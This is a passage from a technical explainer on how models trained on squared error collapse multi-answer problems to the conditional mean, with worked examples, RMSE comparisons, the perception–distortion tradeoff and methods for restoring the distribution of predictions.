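Pan and colleagues tested that explanation on 28 common robot benchmarks. They used the same network designs for squared-error regression and flow matching, because in earlier comparisons the generative policies often also had better designs. The two methods performed about equally on most tasks. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a few, mainly tasks that need high precision, such as inserting one part into another.

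They also examined the flow-matching policy's draws in situations where two actions seemed equally good, such as pushing a T-shaped block from a symmetric position, and found that the draws formed a single cluster. Averaging 64 draws before acting lowered the success rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points on three tasks. If the draws had come from well-separated peaks, averaging them should have lowered it much more.

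In another test, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with ones from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. Flow matching succeeded 72% of the time and regression 64%, compared with 78% and 58% on the human data, so the gap fell from 20 points to 8. They emphasise that a gap remained, but the drop suggests that variation in the human demonstrations may explain part of the original advantage.

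The most direct evidence against the usual explanation is a policy that can give only one answer. It makes a first prediction, then refines it with a second step learned from noisy versions of the correct action. Both steps are trained with squared error, and the policy uses no randomness when the robot acts. It performed about as well as flow matching, so most of flow matching's advantage on these benchmarks seems to come from refining predictions in steps, with noise during training.

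The benchmarks contain few cases with several correct answers, so these results don't show that averaging is harmless in such cases. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of distinct actions per situation in five simulated benchmarks and got averages between 1.0 and 1.2. The same estimator was accurate on test problems with 2, 4 and 16 known answers. The scarcity of such cases may also explain why regression with absolute error and a diffusion model had similar success rates on LIBERO, a result that *Physical AI* cites. Datres and colleagues estimated that LIBERO has no more than 1.03 actions per situation.

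They then trained a surgical robot to grasp tissue in either of two ways. The regression policy averaged the two and never succeeded. One of the generative policies had collapsed to a single way of grasping during training, but it still succeeded 85% of the time because the task required only one valid action rather than the whole distribution.

### When the data hide the other answers

A generative model can also lose answers because of how its training data were collected. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, using an artificial task in which every observation had four equally likely groups of correct actions. Each observation was 16 numbers, only one of which mattered, so no two observations were very close together.

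A diffusion model trained on 1,000 observations with one action each memorised the recorded actions, so it produced only one of the four groups of actions for each observation. Drawing 100 samples instead of 10 barely helped. Another model, trained on the same number of pairs but with 100 actions for each of 10 observations, covered all four groups evenly at those observations. The model trained on one action per observation caught up when the dataset grew to 100,000 pairs, because it then had to generalise across neighbouring observations.

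The same effect lets a squared-error network fit a small dataset by switching its output between +3 and −3. Someone demonstrating a task to a robot can often repeat a situation and act differently, but most inverse problems don't allow this. A simulator computes x from z, so finding many values of z for exactly the same x would require solving the inverse problem first. A model with complex observations therefore needs a training set large enough to include similar observations with different answers.

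## Why does root-mean-square error rank the collapsed model first?

For x = 9, a squared-error network that outputs 0 has a lower RMSE than a normalizing flow that outputs +3 or −3, even though only the flow's outputs are possible answers. The same happens in any problem whose posterior has nonzero variance, and a small extension of the earlier proof that m(x) minimizes expected squared error shows why.

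### Splitting the error into two parts

The earlier proof treated the model's answer f as a fixed number for each x. A flow's answer also depends on random noise, so f can now vary as well. The only requirement is that the model has no information about z except x. For a given x, the model's random noise then has no connection with the true z, so the middle term of the expanded square, 2(f − m)(m − z), still averages to zero. Averaging the other two terms over all observations gives

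mean squared error = average posterior variance + average of (f − m)²

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, use this identity for image restoration, and it holds for both random and fixed predictions. The posterior variance is a property of the problem, so it is the same for every model that receives the same inputs. *How many samples are needed to reliably approximate the best linear estimator* (2021) points out that models' errors then differ only through their distance to the conditional mean. Ranking models by RMSE is therefore the same as ranking them by how close their predictions are to m(x), whether or not those predictions are possible answers.

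### Four ways to answer x = z²

In the running example, m(x) is 0. Both correct answers are √x away from 0, so the posterior variance is x, which averages 25/3, or 8.33, over the dataset. A model that always outputs 0 matches m(x) exactly, so its RMSE is √8.33, or 2.89.

A posterior draw is always √x away from 0, which adds another 8.33 to the mean squared error. The total is 16.67, so the RMSE is 4.08. A model that always answers +√x has the same RMSE, by the same calculation.

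| Method | Answer to x = 9 | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 2.89 | 2.5 |
| Posterior draw | +3 or −3 at random | 4.08 | 2.5 |
| Always +√x | +3 | 4.08 | 2.5 |
| Random number from −5 to 5 | anything | 4.08 | 3.33 |

The last method ignores x. Its average squared distance from 0 is also 8.33, so in this example it has the same RMSE as a draw from the exact posterior, even though that draw recovers z up to its sign.

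The random guesses have a higher MAE than the other three methods, which tie. They tie because every prediction from −√x to +√x has the same average absolute error, √x, which averages 2.5 over the dataset.

The three methods no longer tie on average absolute error when one answer is more likely than the other. If positive numbers are twice as common as negative ones, always answering +3 for an input of 9 gives an average absolute error of 2. Answering with the mean, which is then 1, or with a random draw from the posterior gives 2.67.

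RMSE also improves when a model collapses only partly. Halving every posterior draw lowers the RMSE from 4.08 to 3.23. But the answers to 9 become +1.5 and −1.5, which are wrong because they square to 2.25.

### Why a posterior draw has √2 times the error

The ratio of 4.08 to 2.89 is √2, and it is the same for every problem. A posterior draw varies around m(x) exactly as the true z does, so its average squared distance from m(x) equals the posterior variance. Its mean squared error is therefore twice the minimum, and its RMSE is √2, or about 1.41, times the minimum. The number of peaks makes no difference. (Twice the minimum is also the most that matching the overall distribution of z has to cost, as Freirich and colleagues note.)

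*Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) shows that a generative model's mean squared error is still twice the minimum when the model receives the squared-error prediction instead of the original observation and samples from the possible values of z given that prediction.

A fixed rule for choosing one answer can have a smaller penalty. When +3 is twice as likely as −3, the posterior variance is 8. Always answering +3 gives a mean squared error of 12, so the RMSE is 1.22 times the minimum.

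Averaging several draws also reduces the penalty. *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter, 2022) proves that the average of P independent posterior draws has a mean squared error (P + 1)/P times the minimum. Averaging two draws instead of using one lowers the RMSE over the dataset from 4.08 to 3.54, even though half of the averages for x = 9 are 0.

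They also measured the effect on brain MRI scans, using about a quarter of the usual measurements. Their model was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn random noise into images by training against a second network that is trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. They reported the error as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic version of mean squared error in decibels. A higher PSNR is better, and halving the mean squared error adds about 3 dB.

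| Draws averaged | Mean squared error ÷ minimum, in theory | PSNR gain over one draw, in theory | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 dB | 1.18 dB |
| 8 | 1.125 | 2.50 dB | 2.28 dB |
| 32 | 1.03 | 2.88 dB | 2.59 dB |

The measured gains are close to the theoretical ones partly because Bendel and colleagues tuned the amount of variation in the model's outputs to match the theory at eight draws. The averaged images scored worse on other measures. On DISTS, which estimates how different two images look to a person (lower is better), a single draw scored 0.055 and the average of 32 draws scored 0.084.

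One competing model in the same test had collapsed. Its outputs for a given scan varied about 50 times less than those of Bendel and colleagues' model, and averaging 32 of them raised its PSNR by only 0.03 dB. PSNR for a single output still ranked the collapsed model higher, at 39.4 dB compared with 37.0 dB for theirs. A measure of how closely the outputs matched the true posterior, where lower is better, gave the opposite ranking, with 3.27 for the collapsed model and 1.54 for theirs.

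In *Predicting 3D structure by latent posterior sampling* (2026), the model draws 20 possible reconstructions of an object from one picture. When the draws differ in colour, their average has an intermediate colour and a higher PSNR.

### When a lower RMSE does mean less collapse

Better measurements reduce both the RMSE and the collapse, so a low RMSE is not always a sign of collapse.

Suppose a second instrument reports the sign of z and is sometimes wrong. If it is right 90% of the time and reports a plus sign for x = 9, the answer +3 has a probability of 0.9 and m(x) is 2.4. More reliable instruments move m(x) closer to the correct answers and lower the smallest possible RMSE:

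| Reported sign is right | m(x) for x = 9 | RMSE of m(x) | RMSE of a posterior draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 2.89 | 4.08 |
| 75% | ±1.5 | 2.50 | 3.54 |
| 90% | ±2.4 | 1.73 | 2.45 |
| 99% | ±2.94 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| always | ±3 | 0 | 0 |

*Certain Relations between Mutual Information and Fidelity of Statistical Estimation* (2010) gives the general formula for the smallest possible mean squared error, which is the variance of z minus the variance of m(x). When the inputs carry little information about z, m(x) hardly varies and the error is large. When they determine z, m(x) varies as much as z does and the error is zero.

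A lower best possible RMSE means less collapse when comparing two problems with the same spread of z, or one problem before and after adding an input. Between two models with the same inputs, however, a lower RMSE means that the predictions are closer to m(x), and therefore more collapsed if the other model gives separate possible answers.

Comparing RMSEs can be misleading when only one of the predictions uses the instrument. A posterior draw that uses the 90% instrument has an RMSE of 2.45, which is lower than the collapsed model's RMSE without the instrument (2.89) but higher than its RMSE with it (1.73).

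Predicting close to m(x) is also harmless where the posterior has one narrow peak, because m(x) is then a good answer. If two networks trained on squared error differ in RMSE, the one with the lower RMSE has usually just learned the same average more accurately.

### What a comparison with a constant reveals

A common way to put an RMSE in context is to compare it with that of a constant prediction. The usual measure is

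R² = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance of z)

R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the overall average of z, and 1 for perfect predictions. The squared-error model for x = z² has an R² of 0, so it does no better than always predicting that average. RMSE alone would not have shown this, because 2.89 looks good compared with 4.08.

Predictions drawn from the exact posterior have an R² of 1 − 16.67/8.33 = −1. People usually take a negative R² to mean that a model is worse than no model, but this method gets everything right except the sign, which can't be determined from x.

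You can't tell the cause from an R² of 0 either. The best squared-error model has an R² of 0 in the running example, where x narrows z down to two values, but it would also have an R² of 0 if x had nothing to do with z.

Partial collapse is harder to see. With the 90% instrument, m(x) has an R² of 0.64, which would look respectable in many fields, but it predicts +2.4 or −2.4 for 9, and neither is a possible answer. A posterior draw has an R² of only 0.28. In general, if m(x) has an R² of r, a posterior draw has an R² of 2r − 1, which is negative when r is below 0.5.

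### Is RMSE measuring the wrong thing?

RMSE is defensible because squared error is a correct score for the mean. If someone asks for the average of z given x, then 0 is the right answer for x = 9, and RMSE should rank it first. The problem arises when someone asks for "a prediction" without saying which summary of the posterior they want.

Tilmann Gneiting makes this argument in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) and proposes two remedies. The person requesting a forecast can name the summary they want, such as the mean or the median, and use a score for which that summary is the best answer. Or they can announce the score in advance and let the forecaster work out the best answer to it. Asking for a forecast without specifying the summary or the score, and then scoring it, is in his words "not a meaningful endeavor".

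He illustrates this with a simulated asset price. A "statistician" knows the true mean for each day and forecasts it, while a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05 and an "optimist" always forecasts 5. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist.

The pessimist, however, beat the statistician on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and in this simulation the median is less than half the mean. A fourth forecaster, who knew the score would be absolute error and so reported the median, got 0.86. The optimist came first on relative error, which divides the error by the forecast.

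In x = z², too, a constant has a lower RMSE than a method that uses more information, because a posterior draw is not an estimate of the mean. A fairer comparison would average the draws first. When Baattrup and colleagues averaged 500 draws per case from their flow, the averages had almost the same RMSE as the squared-error network, so the flow had learned the mean about as well as the network.

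Later work repeats Gneiting's advice. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that a mismatched score can lead to badly wrong conclusions about which forecasts are good. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) recommends forecasting whole distributions where possible, and says anyone who needs a single value should specify the summary or the score. *Consistent Scores*, a tutorial for forecast-verification software, applies the same rule to rain, matching squared error with the mean amount and absolute error with the median.

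Baattrup and colleagues are more critical of RMSE, but the two positions are compatible. They call the reliance on point metrics "an evaluation oversight" rather than a failure of the models. The scientists they have in mind want the distribution of z over a dataset, and the mean of each posterior is the wrong summary for that, however accurately a model estimates it.

### When the mean is the right answer

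Acting on the mean is most clearly the best choice when the harm from an error grows with the square of the error. Suppose an engineer knows that an unwanted current of 3 amperes is flowing through a 1-ohm resistor, but both directions are equally likely. The engineer can add a second current to cancel it. Guessing the direction and adding 3 amperes the opposite way leaves either no current or 6 amperes. Heat is proportional to the square of the current, so the average is (0 + 36)/2 = 18 watts. Adding nothing leaves 3 amperes, which produces only 9 watts. The engineer should therefore act on the mean, 0, even though the current is certainly not 0.

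The mean is also good for estimating totals and averages. For the sum of z over 10,000 cases of the running example, predicting the mean, 0, in every case is typically off by about 289. Adding up one posterior draw per case is typically off by about 408. Always answering +√x gives a total of about 25,000, which is far too high, although this method has the same RMSE as the posterior draws.

This works only for totals of z itself. The sum of z² is about 83,000. Squaring the posterior draws and adding them up gives exactly that sum, while doing the same with the zeros gives 0.

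A third advantage of the mean is stability. When +3 and −3 are almost equally likely, a slight change in the reading can flip the most probable answer from one to the other, while the mean hardly moves. Siahkoohi, Aghazade and Gholami (2026), in *Dual-Space Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inference in Constrained Inverse Problems*, argue similarly for using the mean in seismic imaging when the data are very noisy. A search for the single best-fitting model of the rock can settle on a narrow peak created by the noise, whereas the mean averages over the whole posterior. They still sample the full posterior, because different models of the rock may fit the data equally well.

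The mean can also be safer when an invented detail would do harm. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) study *hallucinations* in image restoration, which are realistic details that the true image doesn't contain. They measure uncertainty by the spread of the errors, and prove that when restored images have perfectly realistic statistics, this uncertainty is at least twice the problem's unavoidable uncertainty.

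For example, suppose 1,000 patients each have a scan that leaves a 10% chance of a small lesion. About 100 of them would have one. One posterior draw per patient would also show about 100 lesions, but only about 10 of those would be in patients who really have one. Each patient's mean image would show a lesion at a tenth of its normal contrast. No patient would be shown a clear lesion that isn't there, but a doctor might easily overlook the faint one.

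Neither image is ideal here, and Bendel and colleagues suggest reporting the probability that a disease is present. One could estimate it by making many draws for the same patient and counting how many show a lesion. They caution that it is not yet clear how best to present this uncertainty to radiologists. They also point out that the mean is itself biased. When a model fills in the missing part of a face photograph, the mean leans towards the most common race in the training data.

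### Using predictions in a later regression

Researchers often predict z to study how it affects something else, and for that purpose the mean has an advantage over posterior draws.

Suppose an outcome y depends on z through

y = a + b · z + noise

and a researcher wants the slope b but has only a prediction f of z. Fitting a straight line of y against f gives a slope of Cov(y, f)/Var(f), where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. If x says nothing about y beyond what z already says, this equals

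b · Cov(z, f)/Var(f)

The first case is f = m(x). The true value is z = m(x) + r, where the remainder r averages zero for every x. Therefore r is uncorrelated with m(x), so Cov(z, m) = Var(m) and the fitted slope is b.

Now let f be a posterior draw. The draw and the true value are both equal to m(x) plus a remainder, and the two remainders are independent, so the covariance is again Var(m). But the draw has the same overall distribution as z, so its variance is Var(z), and the fitted slope is

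b · Var(m)/Var(z) = b · R²

where R² is that of m(x). With the 90% instrument, R² is 0.64. If b is 2, using m(x) gives a slope of 2 and using posterior draws gives 1.28. Without the instrument, the draws give a slope of 0. The mean doesn't help there either, because m(x) is always 0 and one can't fit a slope to predictions that never change.

Epidemiologists call this use of the mean *regression calibration*. Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022) explain in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* that the prediction of z must take into account the same background variables as the final regression, such as age and sex. The result is exact for some linear models and approximate for other models, including those with yes-or-no outcomes. The estimated slope is less precise than it would be with the true z.

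One of their examples related high blood pressure to potassium intake, which they estimated from what people reported eating. A 20% higher intake went with 24% lower odds of high blood pressure. The intake estimate accounted for dietary supplement use. When they left supplements out of the final regression, the reduction in odds shrank to 10% and was no longer statistically significant.

Political scientists often use posterior draws instead. The Varieties of Democracy project, for example, publishes posterior draws of its democracy scores alongside its point estimates, and researchers repeat their regression with each set of draws to reflect the uncertainty in the scores. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) shows that this method typically weakens the estimated slopes more than ignoring the uncertainty would.

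Because a quantity like democracy has no natural unit, researchers usually rescale its estimates to a standard deviation of 1. This multiplies the slope by √R², even when the estimates are posterior means. With an R² of 0.64, the slope would be 80% of its true size with rescaled means and 64% with posterior draws.

The draws do badly here because they depend on x but ignore y, which also contains information about z. Jerzak and Jessee's benchmark is a model that estimates z and b jointly from x and y, though this is often difficult.

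A trained network only approximates m(x). *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) distinguishes the model's own error from measurement noise. Any random error in this approximation increases the variance of the predictions but not their covariance with z, so it also weakens the slope.

### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

The mean is useless for some purposes, such as choosing a route around the obstacle in the earlier example. Suppose half the drivers in a robot's training data pass 3 metres to the left of a post's centre and half pass 3 metres to the right. A robot that aims for the mean hits the post every time, but its RMSE is 3 metres, lower than the 4.24 metres of a robot that always passes on the right and never hits the post.

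In this task, the harm an error does is not proportional to its square. Passing on the right when the recorded driver went left is a 6-metre error but does no damage, while a 3-metre error causes a crash. A suitable score would measure whether the robot gets past the post.

Bernard, Wang and Fuge (2022), in *Mean Squared Error may lead you astray when Optimizing your Inverse Design*, tested a change of this kind on the design of heat sinks, which carry heat away from a device. They trained two types of simple model to predict the best shape for given conditions. They chose the models' settings either by minimising the squared difference from known optimal shapes or by evaluating the design objective directly for each predicted shape. The second method gave better designs, though both methods did almost ten times better than starting from a uniform block of material.

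## What does the collapse do to the distribution of predictions, and can it be corrected?

A physicist who wants the histogram of z over a million collisions can accept an error in each collision as long as the errors leave the histogram intact. The errors of a squared-error model don't. They make the histogram too narrow, by an amount that follows from the *law of total variance*, a rearrangement of the earlier formula for the smallest possible mean squared error:

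Var(z) = average posterior variance + Var(m(x))

The first term is how much z varies among cases with the same x. The second is how much the predictions m(x) vary from one x to another. *Flow Matching with Missing Data* (2026) includes a short proof. E denotes an average over all cases. For each x, the posterior variance is the average of z² among cases with that x, minus m(x)², so the first term is E[z²] − E[m(x)²]. The second term is E[m(x)²] − (E[m(x)])². Adding the two cancels E[m(x)²]. Since m(x) and z have the same overall average, the sum is E[z²] − (E[z])², the variance of z.

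The predictions therefore vary less than the true values whenever the posteriors have any width. Var(m(x))/Var(z) is the R² of m(x), as in the earlier regression example, so the predictions have R² times the variance of the true values and √R² times their standard deviation.

For x = z², R² is 0 and every prediction is 0, while the true values are spread evenly from −5 to 5. With the instrument that reports the correct sign 90% of the time, R² is 0.64. Each prediction is 0.8√x with the reported sign, so the predictions are spread evenly from −4 to 4. Out of 10,000 cases, 2,000 have a true value beyond ±4, but no prediction is that large.

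A larger dataset doesn't help. With a million cases the histogram would be smoother, but it would still end at −4 and 4. Baattrup and colleagues emphasise that this is a bias, which any model that approaches m(x) shares.

The law applies only to the variance, so the share of predictions beyond a particular threshold can be higher or lower than the share of true values beyond it. For example, if z is 0 or 10 with equal probability and x gives no information about z, every prediction is 5. Half of the true values are above 4, but all of the predictions are, even though their variance is zero.

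### One peak is enough

The histogram narrows even when each posterior has a single peak and m(x) is a sensible answer. Suppose z follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and the instrument adds independent noise with the same distribution. The reading x then has variance 2, half of which comes from z, so the best prediction is m(x) = x/2, which has variance 2/4 = ½. The posterior variance is also ½, and the two add up to 1, the variance of z, as the law of total variance requires.

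| Histogram of | Variance | Share beyond ±2 | Share beyond ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values z | 1 | 4.6% | 0.27% |
| Readings x | 2 | 15.7% | 3.4% |
| Predictions x/2 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| Posterior draws | 1 | 4.6% | 0.27% |

The shortage of extreme values grows further from the mean. There are about a tenth as many predictions as true values beyond ±2, but fewer than a hundredth as many beyond ±3. Among a million cases, about 2,700 true values are beyond ±3, compared with about 22 predictions. Someone using the predictions to count extreme cases would therefore find far too few, even though each prediction is as accurate as possible.

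### How much variance do real models lose?

Two weather papers from November 2026 measured the loss of variance in *downscaling*, the task of predicting a detailed record from a coarse one. *MERRA-Flow* (Fahad, Breen and colleagues, 2026) started from a NASA weather analysis with cells about 25 km wide and predicted conditions over the United States on a 3 km grid. A detailed simulation served as the truth. At wavelengths from 6 to 54 km, the regression network kept 27% of the true variance in temperature. If the network had learned m(x) exactly, the coarse analysis would determine only 27% of the variance at those scales. Some of the loss could also come from imperfect training.

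The regression's histogram of hourly rainfall lost its upper end. The wettest 0.1% of values started at 7.6 mm per hour in the simulation but at 2.5 mm in the regression's output. They started at 4.4 mm in the coarse analysis, which was the regression's input, so the regression made the extremes less accurate. Yet it had a lower mean absolute error than the coarse analysis, 0.069 mm compared with 0.073 mm. In draws from a flow-matching model, the wettest 0.1% started at 5.1 mm, which is closer to the simulation but still well short of it.

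*MUNDO* derives the same deficit for any weighted sum of the hidden values. If a model receives the average temperature of each day and predicts the hourly values, the daily averages of its predictions have the correct variance because the input determines them, but the hourly departures from those averages vary too little. In the paper's tests on hourly rainfall over Europe, a squared-error network kept 11% of the true variance at the finest spatial scales when it received daily averages, and 1% when it received only one snapshot per day. A flow-matching model kept 35% and 49% in the same two cases, so a model that produces random draws can still have too little variance if it has learned the posterior badly.

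### Does absolute error also narrow the distribution?

Training on absolute error, which predicts the posterior median, does not always narrow the distribution of predictions, even when the posterior has nonzero variance. Baattrup and colleagues say that it does, but they prove the result only for the mean, which squared error predicts, and say that an analogous argument applies to the median.

The running example provides an exception. With the 90% instrument, the median is √x with the reported sign, because that answer has 90% of the probability. Although each posterior has two peaks, these medians are spread evenly from −5 to 5, exactly like the true values.

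Predicting the median can even make the distribution wider than that of the true values. Suppose x is +1 or −1 equally often, and z equals x with probability 0.51 and is otherwise 0. Given x, the median of z is x, because z equals x more than half the time. The medians are therefore +1 and −1 equally often, so their variance is 1, while the variance of the true z is only 0.51. The means given x are +0.51 and −0.51, with a variance of 0.26.

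The proof for the mean requires the remainder, z minus the prediction, to average zero for every x, so it doesn't apply to the median, whose remainder may not average zero. In this example the remainder is either 0 or −x, so it tends to have the opposite sign to the prediction and cancels some of the prediction's variation.

Training on absolute error can still narrow the distribution of predictions severely and, unlike training on squared error, can also shift the overall average. Suppose that on days with a certain weather pattern it rains 10 mm with probability 40% and otherwise stays dry. The mean is 4 mm but the median is 0, so a model trained on absolute error would never predict rain on those days.

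Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta (2026) report a milder version of this in *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG*. They trained networks to predict satellite estimates of daily rainfall in West Africa from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Their loss was absolute error with an extra penalty, up to double the normal amount, for underestimating rain that was heavy for its location. Even so, their U-Net predicted 20% too little rain on average. It predicted more than 50 mm on 0.4% of occasions, compared with 1.1% in the satellite data. They attribute the dryness to the median, which is well below the mean for daily rainfall.

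### The perception–distortion tradeoff

Neither the mean nor the median reliably gives the right distribution. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) studies whether another measure of error would do so in image restoration. It defines *distortion* as the average error between a restored image and the original, by whatever measure, and *perceptual quality* as how closely the distribution of restored images matches that of real images, regardless of which original each one came from.

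In one example, a hidden number can only be −1, 0 or 1, and each reading is that number plus normal noise with variance 1. Suppose the three values have probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. For a reading of 1, the conditional mean of the hidden number is 0.60, which isn't one of the three values. Over all readings, the conditional means fill the whole interval between −1 and 1.

Choosing the most probable value avoids such in-between answers, but the distribution of predictions is still wrong. The probability of 0 is highest when the reading is exactly 0. Even then, by Bayes' theorem, 0 has a weight of 0.20, while +1 and −1 each have a weight of 0.40 · exp(−½), or 0.24, so 0 is never the most probable value. The predictions are +1 half the time and −1 the other half, although a fifth of the true values are 0. Their variance is 1, compared with a true variance of 0.8, so the distribution is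 too wide. The value 0 disappears from the predictions whenever each outer value is more than about 1.65 times as common as 0.

Blau and Michaeli show the same effect with handwritten digits. They drew images at random from 54,000 digits and 5,400 blanks, added noise and then restored them. The mean gave blurry digits unlike any in the collection. The most probable image was more often a blank as the noise grew. Only about one image in eleven was blank, but all the blanks are identical, so before the noisy image was seen, a blank was 5,400 times as likely as any particular digit image. When the noise hides most of the evidence, this difference is enough to make the blank the most probable image. All the digits together may still be far more probable than a blank, but their probability is divided among thousands of slightly different images.

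No choice of error measure solves this in general. Blau and Michaeli prove that if the observation leaves some ambiguity and the measure has a unique best prediction, the distribution of predictions either already differs from the true distribution or can be made to differ by an arbitrarily small change to the problem. For example, the medians with the 90% instrument match the true distribution when positive and negative numbers are equally common, but if 51% of the numbers are positive, only 50.8% of the medians are.

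Their main theorem describes the best possible match between the distributions at each level of distortion. Allowing more distortion can't make the best match worse, because every method allowed before is still allowed. For most measures of the difference between distributions, the curve of smallest mismatch against distortion is also convex. To see why, suppose a coin toss decides which of two methods to use for each image. The distortion is then the average of the two methods' distortions, and the mismatch is at most the average of their mismatches. Because the curve is convex, a given reduction in distortion worsens the match most when distortion is already close to its minimum.

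A method far from the limit can improve in both accuracy and realism, but near the limit it must give up some of one to gain more of the other. When Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms for enlarging photographs, none combined very low distortion with very realistic output. The most realistic algorithms had nearly √2 times the RMSE of the most accurate, and √2 is the ratio for posterior draws compared with the posterior mean.

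### What does a correct histogram cost?

Freirich and colleagues found exactly how much the squared error must rise for the distribution of predictions to match the true one perfectly. Their formula uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the values of one distribution must move to turn it into another. The squared distance, W², is the smallest average squared gap that can be achieved by pairing each value from one distribution with a value from the other. For single numbers, the best pairing matches the values in order, from smallest to largest. For example, the values −1, 0 and 1 pair with −3, 0 and 3, which gives W² = (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67.

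The formula is

least squared error with a correct marginal distribution = minimum + W²

where W is the distance between the distribution of m(x) and that of z. It follows from the earlier split of the squared error into the average posterior variance, which is the minimum, and the average of (f − m)². If the predictions f must have the same distribution as z, the smallest possible average of (f − m)² is W² by definition.

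This also explains why the total is at most twice the minimum. One possible pairing matches each m(x) with the true z of the same case. The average squared gap for this pairing is the average posterior variance, and the best pairing can't have a larger one.

In the running example, correcting the distribution requires the full doubling of squared error. Because m(x) is always 0, every pairing has the same average squared gap, 8.33, which is also the minimum squared error. The total is 16.67, exactly the error of a posterior draw, and no predictor with a flat histogram from −5 to 5 can have a lower error. Freirich and colleagues show that posterior draws have the lowest error possible with the correct distribution when some components of z can be recovered perfectly and the best estimate of the others is a constant. They think this is rare in practice.

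### Stretching the predictions

When m(x) varies with x, stretching it can add much less squared error than drawing from the posterior. In the normal example, m(x) has a standard deviation of 0.71 and z has a standard deviation of 1, so multiplying the predictions by √2 gives them exactly the same distribution as z. The average squared change is (1 − 0.71)², or 0.086. This raises the squared error from 0.5 to 0.586, an increase of 17%, compared with 100% for a posterior draw.

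More generally, if z and m(x) are both normal and r is the square root of R², the extra squared error is a fraction (1 − r)/(1 + r) of the minimum:

| R² of m(x) | Stretch factor | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 3% |
| 0.64 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 52% |

The row for 0.64 also applies to x = z² with the 90% instrument, because m(x) and z are both evenly spread in that example. Stretching 0.8√x by 1.25 gives √x with the reported sign, so in this case the correction repairs the histogram and makes every prediction a possible answer.

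The correction can also be partial. Freirich and colleagues prove that, for every intermediate level of match, a weighted average of m(x) and the best prediction with a correct distribution gives the lowest squared error. Closing half of the distance to the true distribution adds only a quarter of the extra squared error that a full correction would, or about 4% in the normal example. But the intermediate predictions need not be possible answers. The halved posterior draws described earlier have the lowest squared error for their level of match.

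Stretching also introduces errors that don't appear in the overall histogram. For a reading of 4 in the normal example, the average true value is 2, but the stretched prediction is 2.83. Among all cases with readings above some positive threshold, the stretched predictions are on average 41% too high. The original predictions are right on average for any group selected by x, although they vary too little within the group.

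*MUNDO* describes the general limitation that stretching only amplifies the variation x already explains, while the missing variation is the part x doesn't explain. An alternative is to add random noise to m(x). In the normal example, noise of variance ½ turns the prediction into an exact posterior draw. In the running example, normal noise with the right variance of 8.33 would give a bell-shaped histogram, with 8% of its values outside the possible range. Adding noise therefore works only if the noise has the right shape for each x, and learning that shape amounts to learning the posterior.

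### Correcting a rainfall histogram

Meteorologists often use a more flexible kind of stretching called *quantile mapping*, which replaces each prediction with the observed value of the same rank. If a prediction is higher than 90% of a model's predictions, it becomes the value that is higher than 90% of the observations. Sagna and colleagues applied this to their networks' predictions. They also trained a GAN that adds random detail to the output of the best network, a U-Net that received ERA5's rainfall estimate as an additional input.

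| Prediction | RMSE (mm per day) | Correlation with observations | 99th percentile ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 8.58 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| U-Net after quantile mapping | 9.83 | 0.59 | 1.05 |
| One draw from the GAN | 11.71 | 0.42 | 1.02 |

Both methods made heavy rain about as common as it should be. Quantile mapping raised the squared error by 31% and the GAN by 86%. The theory is only a rough guide here because the U-Net had not learned the conditional mean exactly, but it correctly predicts that stretching raises the squared error less than a random draw, which nearly doubles it.

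Whether quantile mapping improved the forecasts depends on what they are used for. With mapping, the U-Net without ERA5's rainfall estimate predicted 35% of rainfall above 40 mm, up from 20%, but false alarms also rose from 53% to 72% of its predictions of such rainfall. The mapping made the rain heavier where the network had already predicted it, so the maps still lacked fine detail.

### Penalising the wrong distribution during training

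Instead of correcting the predictions afterwards, one can add a penalty to the training loss when their distribution is wrong. A common choice is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares two sets of numbers through the similarity of their members. One possible measure of similarity is

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2)

The similarity k(a, b) is 1 when a and b are equal and close to 0 when they are far apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two predictions, plus the average similarity between two true values, minus twice the average similarity between a prediction and a true value. With this k, the squared MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

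Suppose half of the true values are +3 and half are −3. If every prediction is 0, the squared MMD is 1 + 0.5 − 0.02 = 1.48. If half of the predictions are +3 and half are −3, the squared MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, even if every prediction has the wrong sign, because it is calculated from the two pooled sets without matching each prediction to its true value.

A network trained on squared error plus such a penalty can therefore have a perfect histogram and still give wrong answers. For x = z², one can sort all the observations and spread them evenly over the range from −5 to 5, so that the smallest x gets −5, the middle one gets 0 and the largest gets 5. Since √x is spread evenly between 0 and 5, this rule is

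f(x) = 2√x − 5

The histogram of f(x) is exactly flat, so any penalty on the histogram is zero. But the prediction for x = 9 is 1, whose square is 1, not 9. The prediction is a possible answer only at x = 25 and x = 25/9. The mean absolute error is 3.33, which is worse than the 2.5 from always predicting 0 and the same as from random guesses that ignore x.

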